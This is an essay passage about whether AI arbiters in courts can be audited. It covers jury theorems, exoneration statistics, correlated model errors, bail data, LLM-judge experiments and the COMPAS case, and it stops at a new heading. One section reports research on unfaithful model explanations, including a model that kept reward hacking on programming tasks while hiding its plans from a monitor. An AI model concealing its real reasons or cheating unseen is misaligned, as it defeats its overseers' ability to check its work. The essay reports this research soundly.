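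If Dworkin was right, an AI arbiter that gave the grandson the estate would have made a mistake. On Hart's view, it would have made a rule, and the objection would be that nobody had authorised it to. Either way, an auditor has no known answer to check the verdict against, because Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, is imaginary. The dispute also limits what statistics can show. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann name the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption behind mathematical claims about the wisdom of groups. Calculations of accuracy are therefore much better suited to deciding whether a tenant paid the rent than whether a murderer should inherit.

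### Counting wrongful convictions

A lack of exonerations for crimes such as car theft is very weak evidence that everyone convicted of them was guilty, because about 95% of felony convictions follow a guilty plea and hardly anyone investigates those convictions afterwards. In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. He divided the known exonerations, nearly all of them for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion, which treats every conviction without an exoneration as correct.

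*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) examines instead the cases that receive the most scrutiny. Prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers, and courts review their cases repeatedly. Between 1973 and 2004, American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death, and 117 of them, or 1.6%, were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That share is too low to use as an error rate, because some prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two and 36% had moved to ordinary prison, where the search for mistakes mostly stops. Once the threat of execution was gone, the rate of exoneration fell to about an eighth of its previous level.

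To correct for this, Gross and colleagues used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a trial. Suppose 100 people arrive on death row and one proves his innocence in the first ten years. The state then moves 49 to ordinary prison. Of the 50 who remain, one more proves his innocence in the next ten years. A simple count gives an exoneration rate of 2%. The Kaplan-Meier method multiplies the chances of not being exonerated in each period, 0.99 × 0.98 = about 0.97, which gives a rate of about 3%. In effect, it assumes that the 49 who left would have been exonerated as often as the others had they stayed.

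With the real data, the method gives 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. The assumption about people who left is doubtful, since judges and governors sometimes spare a prisoner because they doubt his guilt. Gross and colleagues therefore also tried assuming that none of the executed prisoners would ever have been exonerated, and that those moved to prison would have been exonerated twice as often as average. This raised the estimate slightly, to 4.4%. If one in ten of the exonerated prisoners was guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. About 4% looks credible as a minimum for death sentences, because some innocent prisoners never manage to prove their innocence. Gross and colleagues warn against applying this figure to other crimes.

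Even an exoneration does not always prove that the original verdict was wrong. *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* points out that not every case in the US National Registry of Exonerations has clear outside proof of innocence. By January 2019 the registry listed 2,364 cases, while the Innocence Project, which counts only people cleared by DNA, listed 362.

Exonerations would also come too late to test an AI arbiter. Exonerating prisoners sentenced to death took ten years on average, and a court would have replaced the model several times by then. Exonerations also don't reveal guilty people whom a court acquitted. A court could give the arbiter the original trial evidence from old exoneration cases and see whether it convicts, but a language model may have already read about the famous ones.

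Appeals are quicker, but they mostly don't test whether a verdict is correct. According to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*, American appeals generally deal with procedural errors and rarely end in exoneration. If appeal courts upheld 98% of an arbiter's convictions, that would be some evidence that it handled procedure well, but very little evidence that it relied on the right witnesses.

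### When judge and jury disagree

A court can learn something about accuracy without knowing the truth in any single case, if two deciders consider the same evidence. In the 1950s the Chicago researchers Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided the criminal cases that juries were deciding in front of them. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, reprint the results for 3,576 trials:

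| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 14% | 3% |
| Judge would have convicted | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. This figure counts half of the hung juries, which reached no verdict, as agreements and half as disagreements. Leaving those trials out gives 80%, and counting them all as disagreements gives about 75%.

Now suppose that judge and jury are equally accurate, each right with probability *p*, and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

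*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.78, which gives *p* = (1 + √0.56)/2 ≈ 0.87.

Each would then be wrong in about one trial in eight. The equation has a second solution, in which each is right with probability 0.13, because two deciders who are usually wrong also tend to agree. The one-in-eight estimate therefore assumes that courts are right more often than chance.

A weaker conclusion holds even if judges and juries aren't equally accurate and don't err independently. Whenever they disagree about guilt, one of them is wrong. In a hundred trials they give 200 verdicts, and the 22 disagreements contain 22 wrong ones. Their average error rate is therefore at least 11%. Juries might have made all 22 of those errors, or judges might have.

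The error rate could also be much higher, because judge and jury can agree on a wrong verdict. If their mistakes were independent, this would happen in under 2% of trials. But both hear the same witnesses, and a good liar may fool them both. If they agreed on the wrong verdict in 10% of trials, their average accuracy would be only 79%, and the table would look the same. For this reason, Spencer regards such estimates as optimistic. Leaving out hung juries, he puts jury accuracy at no more than about 89% for the 1950s trials and 87% for a set of 290 trials from 2000 and 2001.

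Eisenberg and colleagues analysed the newer trials, from Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, and found 75% agreement when they split hung juries as Kalven and Zeisel had. The rate ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in the county around Phoenix. Prosecutors in different cities may bring different kinds of cases to trial, so the range doesn't show that Washington's courts are less accurate. Both studies also rely on judges' questionnaire answers about how they would have decided, and those answers had no consequences for the defendants.

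In most of the disagreements, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues found that juries wanted stronger evidence before they would convict. Kalven and Zeisel had another explanation. According to *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010), they thought close evidence "liberated" juries to act on values outside the law. If the jury that acquitted Clive Ponting was one of these, calling its verdict an error assumes that juries are only supposed to apply the law. The minimum of 11% holds only if the judge and jury were supposed to answer the same question by the same standard.

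Agreement is also an unreliable way to grade an AI arbiter. The judges in the 1950s study would have convicted in 83% of the trials, so a program that convicted every defendant without considering the evidence would have agreed with them more often than the juries did.

### Why eleven copies are no better than one

A court might hope to make up for fallible deciders by using more of them. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this succeeds. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem concerns voters who are each right with the same probability, above one half, and whose votes are independent. The majority of such a group becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. For 11 deciders who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if at least six of them are:

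Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) of C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11−*k*) ≈ 0.92.

C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* deciders out of 11. Together, eleven mediocre deciders are right about 92% of the time.

Eleven identical copies of one model are still right 70% of the time when they vote, because they all get the same cases wrong. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves more generally that perfectly correlated models gain nothing from voting. A court could make the copies vary by having each pick its words partly at random. But *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, as copies are added, the vote's accuracy only approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Voting therefore removes occasional errors but not frequent ones. If the model misreads the rule on late rent in nine runs out of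 ten, a vote of eleven runs will almost always produce the misreading.

Human jurors aren't independent in Condorcet's sense either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a secret ballot stops jurors copying one another, but they have still all heard the same evidence. If a liar in the case looks honest, each juror might be right only 30% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 such jurors would then be right about 8% of the time.

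The practical question is how much independence people and machines have. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge, among other tasks, whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effective votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

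The nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones, and when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Panels of ten people carried as much information as four to six independent people, but Kohli simulated those panels by drawing answers at random from a large pool. Twelve jurors who have heard the same closing speech are probably less independent. The tasks also weren't legal cases, and an answer counted as right if it was the one most of 100 people had given.

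Correlated errors also weaken a traditional protection for defendants, which is to require more than a bare majority to convict. Suppose 11 deciders each wrongly find an innocent person guilty 30% of the time, and nine votes are needed to convict. If their errors are independent, they will convict about six of every 10,000 innocent defendants. If they are identical copies, they will convict 3,000, even if all 11 votes are required. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used the votes of 28 language models, adds that errors may be more strongly correlated in one kind of case than in another. A court would therefore have to measure the correlation separately for innocent and guilty defendants, using cases in which it knows who was innocent.

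### The people nobody released

We can check a bail decision by seeing whether the defendant commits an offence before trial, but only if he was released. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them offend. A program would jail the same number of people, but it would jail 100 whom the judge released, 50 of whom offended, and release 100 whom the judge jailed. The court's records can't show how many of the second group would have offended if released, because they were in jail. If 20 would have, the program's total is 110 offenders, which is better than the judge's, but if 60 would have, its total is 150, which is worse.

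Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whose New York simulation favoured the algorithm, partly solved this problem. Courts assign bail cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would jail, and those people's behaviour after release is on record. The researchers could therefore start with the people whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was as strict as the strict judges, and count the offences actually committed by the rest. This comparison can't cover people whom even the lenient judges jailed, so researchers have to infer their behaviour from released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have jailed a man because of something the records omit, such as a threat he shouted at his wife in court.

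Asylum decisions are even harder to check, because a state that refuses an applicant and sends her home rarely learns whether she was right to be afraid.

### An audit for an AI arbiter

No single check is enough, so a court would have to combine several that fail in different ways. To check an arbiter that decides evictions, the court could use hidden test cases, altered files, blind decisions by human judges, and appeals.

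The people writing a test case first decide what happened, for example that the tenant paid, and then write the bank statement, the muddled text messages and the landlord's false letter. The correct legal answer is harder to settle in advance. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,042 questions over several rounds and edited 93% of them before approval. But most areas of law had only one specialist, and the team did not measure how often specialists would have disagreed. A court testing an AI arbiter should have several lawyers answer each question separately and keep only the questions on which they agree. It should also require the AI to write full rulings, because the best model in the Colombian study got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, while no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness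 of its written answers.

Test cases that the developers never see can catch misread rules and bad arithmetic, but it takes a great many to show that an arbiter rarely makes mistakes. If it decides 300 of them correctly, the court can be about 95% confident that the arbiter's error rate on such cases is below 1%. Over 100,000 eviction cases, an error rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 wrong verdicts. The test also doesn't cover situations that the test writers didn't think of, including a hidden cue planted by a hacker.

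Volokh proposed changing an irrelevant detail of a case to see whether the ruling changes. If it does, the ruling is suspect, and testers can tell this without knowing the correct verdict. But an arbiter that misreads the law in the same way for everyone will pass this test, and so will one that always rules for the landlord. Testers should therefore change relevant facts too. If they add a receipt showing that a tenant paid the disputed rent and the ruling against the tenant stays the same, the arbiter isn't using the evidence.

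Blind decisions by judges are the only one of these checks that looks at a representative sample of real cases. Two judges should decide each sampled case separately, without seeing the arbiter's ruling. With three deciders, the court no longer has to assume that all are equally accurate. If errors are independent, any two deciders with accuracies *p* and *q* agree at a rate *a* for which

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) = 2*a* − 1.

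Suppose the two judges agree with each other in 82% of cases, and each agrees with the arbiter in 74%. The three equations then give 90% accuracy for each judge and 80% for the arbiter, again assuming that each is right more than half the time. As with judges and juries, the calculation is unreliable if their errors aren't independent. If the judges trained together and share a mistaken view of late rent, it will overstate their accuracy and understate that of an arbiter that got the law right. The court should have other lawyers read the files on which the three disagree to find out why. It should also publish separate counts of disagreements in favour of landlords and in favour of tenants, because a high overall rate of agreement can hide a bias towards one side.

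An appeal brings in somebody who knows the case better than any auditor and badly wants to find the mistake. A tenant who handed her landlord cash in front of her sister may notice that the ruling ignored this, while an audit of a few hundred files is unlikely to include her case. Appeals can check facts only if the human judge hears the evidence again, rather than looking only for legal errors. Even then, they miss errors when the person wronged is too tired, poor or frightened to appeal, and wrongful acquittals where the prosecution can't appeal.

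All four checks can fail together when the evidence itself is false. A forged receipt good enough to deceive the arbiter may also deceive two judges and an appeal court. Only new evidence will expose it, perhaps years later, so the court should keep its files and give some public body the power to reopen cases. Such bodies have done little of this so far. In *European exonerations*, a study of wrongful convictions across Europe, a dedicated review body contributed to only 12 of 144 exonerations. The rest came about mostly because somebody kept working on that particular case.

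## How AI models perform as judges, and whether their reasons can be trusted

Researchers have tried several of these checks on language models, mostly with simplified cases. The best-known tests reuse cases that real judges decided in earlier experiments, so researchers can compare the model's rulings with the judges' rulings on the same cases. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, ran two such tests with Shivam Saran. In both, the model followed the law more closely than the judges had, though Posner doubts that this made it a better judge.

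### A war crimes appeal

The first case was an appeal, adapted from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, that raised one easily understandable point of law. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide it. Each judge saw one of four versions, which differed in whether an earlier decision favoured the defendant and in whether the papers made him look sympathetic, though his character had no bearing on the legal point.

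The earlier decision had no detectable effect on the judges, but they upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Only about 15 judges considered each defendant, so the true gap could be much smaller. A later version of the study, with 299 judges in seven countries, also found that precedent hardly mattered.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Unlike the judges, it followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like a human judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to take sympathy into account, as they explain in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Lawyers call it formalism when a judge applies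 the stated rule and disregards sympathy and consequences.

Spamann and Klöhn deliberately used a weak precedent, which a good judge might reasonably decide not to follow. GPT-4o's adherence to it is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The experiment shows what influenced the model's decisions, but it can't show that the model got the law right.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary car accident case involving two states, Kansas and Nebraska. The accident happened in one state, and both parties lived in the other. The judges had to choose which state's law applied, and the choice could affect how much the injured person received.

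The correct choice of law depended on the state in which the hypothetical judge sat. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In this case, that was the state where both parties lived. The researchers also swapped the two states and varied which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions in all.

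In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran reported that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did. Klerman and Spamann (2024) report that the judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard.

GPT-5's perfect score on eight versions of one problem is strong evidence only for that problem, and courts decide many other kinds of questions. The judges also worked without their clerks, who would normally research such a technical question. Klerman and Spamann published their experiment years before GPT-5 existed, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of it.

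### When judges depart from the rule

Posner and Saran argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength" (quoted by Norton and Rapoport), because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. Their second argument draws on an experiment in Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), in which 91 students from elite law schools decided the war crimes appeal. The students followed the law and ignored sympathy, much as GPT-4o later did. Since most people think judges are better at judging than students are, Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o was worse than the judges. Posner asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

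The comparison with students proves little. Judges may be better than students at most of the job but worse at ignoring what they should ignore, just as experienced drivers probably check their mirrors less often than learners do, even though they should still check them.

The argument about bad results is better, but the war crimes appeal doesn't support it. The judges weren't exercising equity, because the law and the evidence were the same for both defendants, who differed only in how sympathetic they seemed. That difference affected whether judges upheld the conviction, not just the length of the sentence, and the less sympathetic man fared worse.

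The car accident case offers a little more support. The judges didn't favour the more sympathetic party, so sympathy can't explain their departures from the law. But Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, did find some bias towards the injured party. In an early draft, *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2021) wrote that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to cap it. A judge who thought the cap unjust might do that on purpose. But judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule, which looks more like habit than wisdom. Posner and Saran accept that some of these "errors" may be legitimate, because a standard leaves a judge some discretion.

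To help separate good judgement from error, researchers could give judges several cases governed by the same rule, each with a harsher result than the last. If judges departed from the rule more often as the result grew harsher, and other lawyers who read the files agreed with them, the departures would look like good judgement. If they departed just as often when the rule gave a fair result, they would be making mistakes.

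If the departures are only mistakes, two people with the same injuries can receive very different sums because one judge misapplied a technical rule. A program that applied the rule correctly would treat them more fairly. D'Amato wanted to give computers this kind of preliminary question in 1977, and GPT-5's result is the best evidence so far that he was right. But applying the rule correctly doesn't help in the case of the dying burglar, whose forty-month sentence already followed it.

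Judges can also soften a rule without secretly ignoring it. Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, told Rapoport that if the law compels a bad result, "I will hold my nose and do it". She might add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider, and she often warns lawyers beforehand that they should settle. An AI arbiter could similarly apply the rule, state that the result seems unjust, and send the case to a human judge with the power to change it. That would keep most of the consistency and make any departure from the rule visible.

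Formalism may not be a permanent feature of language models either, since Posner and Saran changed only GPT-4o's instructions, not its training. Models also differ sharply on questions where the law permits more than one attitude. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of whether models would advise breaking a contract. Many American lawyers think a company may break a contract whenever it would still gain after paying compensation, while others think a promise should normally be kept. GPT-5 advised breach 100% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, and advising a client isn't the same as judging a case. Still, a court choosing between these two models might also be choosing a philosophy of contract, probably without any debate.

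### Writing a judgment in Poland

Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska is a small part of a judge's work. Writing a whole judgment is a harder test, and candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber must do it in two hours. The chamber decides disputes about public contracts. Candidates need a professional legal qualification and at least five years' experience. They first answer 50 multiple-choice questions with three options each, then write the judgment, and finally have an interview.

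Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the first two parts: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and Bielik-11B-v2.6, a much smaller Polish model. In some runs the models relied on their training, and in others a search system gave them relevant laws and rulings. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. They cited the wrong provisions, invented material and argued poorly.

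The test also revealed a problem with how developers measure progress. The team had prepared with five past exams and got fairly good results. They also had other models grade the answers, but these grades often differed from the official examiners'. A court that bought an AI arbiter based on such grades could therefore get one whose judgments experienced lawyers find inadequate.

All three models were more than a year old by October 2026, and newer ones might well pass. In the Colombian test, the models were better at recognising a correct answer than at writing a sound judgment. Karp and colleagues describe the same gap in a Brazilian study, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did badly when they had to draft a legal petition. Examiners would need to mark newer models' judgments to show that the gap has closed.

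Models can be unreliable even on narrow questions about what a word means. In 2024 an American appeal judge, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots whether fitting an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not affect the result. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions of this kind and found that changing a question's format could change the answer, so a litigant could lose because of how a clerk phrased the prompt. It also found that models often disagreed with people about what ordinary words covered.

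### Changing one detail in a Chinese judgment

GPT-4o ignored sympathy in one appeal on a point of law, but this doesn't show that models are impartial in general. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from several countries on Chinese criminal cases. They started with 1,100 real judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the judge's age, or whether the trial was broadcast online. They varied 65 kinds of detail in all and left out cases in which the law made the detail relevant, as a defendant's job can be in a bribery case. This produced 177,100 sets of facts.

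They measured inconsistency by counting how often the sentence changed when the detail did. Inconsistency alone isn't bias, since half the changes could be harsher and half more lenient. To find bias, they estimated an equation for each kind of detail, which in simplified form is

ln(sentence in months + 1) = *b* × (1 if the detail changed, otherwise 0) + an allowance for the particular case + random error.

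The allowance means each case is compared only with other versions of itself. If *b* is 0.05 for women, the model gives women sentences about 5% longer than it gives men for the same crime, or two extra months on a 40-month sentence. Testing many details will produce a few such differences by chance, so the team also assessed the overall pattern.

A July 2025 study found inconsistency and bias across the models it tested, with more pronounced bias for personal characteristics such as sex and ethnicity. Larger and newer models did no better. All of the models predate the study, so the results are not evidence about the models of late 2026, but they are a reason to test a new model rather than assume that progress has removed its biases.

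Hu and colleagues found that the more accurate models were more biased. They measured accuracy by how close a model's sentence came to the real judge's, so a model that imitates judges well probably imitates their prejudices too. They also found that less consistent models showed less bias, perhaps because random variation hid it. Making a model more consistent might therefore make a bias easier to detect, but also more certain to affect every defendant.

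The study didn't run the same test on human judges, so it can't show whether defendants would be better off with a human judge. Mock jury research allows some comparison. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* summarises work in which GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet considered sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and convicted less readily, but they showed the same psychological biases. So GPT-4o could resist an irrelevant fact in a legal appeal and still be biased when it had to decide what happened.

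### The better advocate

A judge has to respond to argument without just rewarding the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) designed a way to measure how well models do this. They chose 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so there was no agreed right answer to score against.

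OpenAI's o1 briefly summarized the facts and main legal arguments of each case. Several models then wrote arguments for both sides as advocates, some more persuasive than others. Other models, acting as judges, read the facts with one argument from each side. Because the facts stayed the same while the advocates changed, any systematic change in the result had to come from the advocacy.

Suppose an employer wins 80% of the time when it has the stronger advocate, and 50% of the time when the two sides swap advocates. The 30-point difference measures how much the better advocate affects the outcome. A difference of zero could mean the judge is ignoring the arguments, while one close to 100 would mean the advocates' skill decides almost every case.

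Suttle and Lillis also changed the order of the arguments and separated legal content from style, because a litigant can fairly win by citing a precedent her opponent missed, but not by speaking second or writing more elegantly. They also expected the results to depend on how much local law a model had learned, since models are trained on far more American law than Irish law. A model that has learned little Irish law is less able to check a confident but mistaken argument.

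Tests like this also need human judges for comparison. Richer litigants already hire better lawyers, presumably because it helps. If swapping the advocates changed the employer's chances of winning by 30 percentage points with a model as judge and by 40 with human judges, the model would reduce the advantage of money. But a fair test would let the advocates practise on the model first, as real litigants would.

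### Checking whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even a model that does well in all these tests may give reasons that had nothing to do with its ruling. A tenant who reads that she lost because she had no receipt will look for one, and she will waste her appeal if she really lost because of her clumsy phrasing. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer.

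To test whether an AI model's stated reasons can be trusted, researchers alter a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes, as Volokh would when testing for bias. They then check whether the new explanation mentions the altered detail.

Suppose a court tests an AI judge by adding a line to 1,000 eviction files saying that the tenant has complained to a newspaper. The AI's ruling changes in 90 cases, compared with 30 when it rules again on the unaltered files, so the line probably changed about 60 rulings. If only six of those rulings mention the newspaper, the stated reasons left out its influence nine times out of ten.

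Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always labelled "A". The models began to choose A even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. The team also gave them ambiguous stories about two people of different races and asked which had done something wrong. The models often followed a stereotype and justified the choice with weak evidence from the story. When the researchers swapped the evidence between the two people, a model might weigh the evidence differently and still blame the same person.

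The working that recent models write out could in principle reveal more. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its working 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a litigant shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign of honesty.

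The results are better when a model can't solve a problem without writing out its steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them step by step, and the models then nearly always revealed that they had used them. In court, if a model adds up five years of lost wages, its written steps are probably the ones that produced the total. But it can form an impression that a witness sounds dishonest without writing any steps, and that impression may come from the witness's dialect.

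Training can also make the problem worse. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat at programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan. Similarly, if a vendor trained an AI arbiter never to mention a tenant's race, race might still influence the ruling without appearing in the reasons. Courts also can't count on newer models being easier to check. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

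### Human judges fail the test too

Spamann and Klöhn in effect ran the same test on federal judges. The defendant's character affected whether the judges upheld his conviction, but their written reasons didn't mention his character. The judges wrote about the precedent, which had made no detectable difference to their decisions, and about other legal and policy points. A reader would have learned almost nothing from those reasons about why one defendant's conviction was more likely to be upheld than the other's.

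The judges may have believed the reasons they gave. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. People seem to explain many of their choices by working out what reason a sensible person would have.

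Posner thinks models inherit this habit from judges. He calls the gap between how courts justify decisions and how they reach them "the paradox of the official story". A model learns law largely from published opinions, which contain the justifications but leave out the motives, so it may become very good at writing the official story. In the same lecture, he said it wasn't clear that the reasons a model gives are the motives for its decisions. His own experiments give equal grounds for doubting the reasons a judge gives.

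A defendant can't reject an AI arbiter just because its stated reasons may not be the real ones, unless he has grounds to expect better from a human judge. One ground is that lawyers will hold a judge to the reasons she gives in public by quoting them to her in later cases. On an appeal panel, her colleagues can also question her reasons before she signs the opinion.

A program is still easier to test than a human judge. The study of federal judges couldn't show which of them were swayed by sympathy, because each decided the appeal only once.

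Unfaithful reasons matter more when a reader has no other way to check the ruling. Volokh would accept the best justification for a result, whatever actually produced the result. That is reasonable when a ruling rests on a lease term requiring 14 days' notice, because the tenant's lawyer can read the lease and check the argument. It is much less reasonable when the ruling rests only on the landlord being the more believable witness, because the lawyer has nothing to check that against. If the true cause was the tenant's accent, the stated reason would hide it.

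### Results that would justify reliance

A court could reasonably rely on a model for small claims that depend on documents if hidden test cases and blind comparisons with judges showed that the model made no more mistakes than the judges did, and that its mistakes didn't fall mainly on one group of litigants. The Polish exam shows why lawyers, rather than other models, should mark its rulings. Swapping the two sides' advocates should change the model's rulings no more than it changes the judges'.

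The model's reasons need a separate test. If it writes that a tenant lost because she had no receipt, testers could add a receipt and run the case again. She should now win, unless the first ruling gave another sufficient reason against her. If she still loses, and the model cites a late notice it hadn't mentioned before, the missing receipt was not the real reason. If this happened in 10 of 500 rulings, a court could probably accept it for claims of a few hundred pounds, provided every loser could get a fresh hearing from a judge. If it happened in 150, losers couldn't rely on the reasons when appealing, even if most of the rulings were correct.

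None of the studies described here comes close to justifying an AI arbiter in a contested criminal trial. GPT-5's perfect score came from a civil case with settled facts, but many trials depend on whom to believe. A model that reads a transcript may judge witnesses better than a jury that watches them, since people are bad at spotting liars from their manner. To show that it does, researchers would need cases in which they knew who had lied, and would have to check that accents and surnames didn't affect the model's judgment. Even then, the model's explanation of why it believed one witness would deserve less trust than the rest of its judgment.

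## What happened when opaque systems decided about people

Most evidence about what happens when people can't check a machine's decision comes from systems far simpler than a language model. Wisconsin's courts used a statistical risk score, Australia used one line of arithmetic, Michigan used software that matched wage records, and the British Post Office used faulty accounting software. Officials chose to rely on each system, and in every case except Wisconsin's, a court or the government later accepted that many of the results were wrong.

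### Eric Loomis's risk score

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report with three COMPAS scores for the risk that he would offend before trial, offend again, or commit a violent crime. All three were high. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he refused probation. He gave Loomis six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

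The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) shows how little anyone in the case knew about COMPAS scores. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. Loomis could check 21 answers about his past, such as how many times police had arrested him, but not how much each answer counted. He argued that the program counted being a man as a risk, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The judges asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. They also refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Justice Shirley Abrahamson thought this was a mistake because "the court needed all the help it could get".

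The court upheld the sentence unanimously, largely because the sentencing judge had said it "would have been exactly the same" without the scores. But he said this after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody, perhaps not even the judge, could check whether it was true. The federal judges who decided the war crimes appeal also gave reasons that left out what had influenced them.

For future cases, the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports to include a warning to judges that the formula is secret and that some studies have found it unfair to minorities. The warning is hard to use because a judge can't tell from it whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or as a 3.

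The secrecy may have protected little. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. If the state had published a formula with four weights, Loomis could have recalculated his score himself.

Nobody showed that his own scores were wrong, and he received no new sentence and no compensation. A single risk score is almost impossible to refute, because a man with a 70% chance of reoffending may well not reoffend. But researchers can test scores in bulk without seeing the formula. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the court cited ProPublica's own investigation of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white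 defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, saying that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

Both sides could be right. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, the program flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. The share of harmless people it wrongly flags is then

*r*/(1 − *r*) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6,

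where *r* is the share of the group who reoffend. If half of one group reoffend, the program wrongly flags 40% of the others. If a quarter of the other group reoffend, it wrongly flags only 13%. So a score can mean the same thing for both groups and still put a much heavier burden on the harmless members of one. Publishing the formula would not tell a court which kind of equality matters more.

### Dividing a year's income by 26

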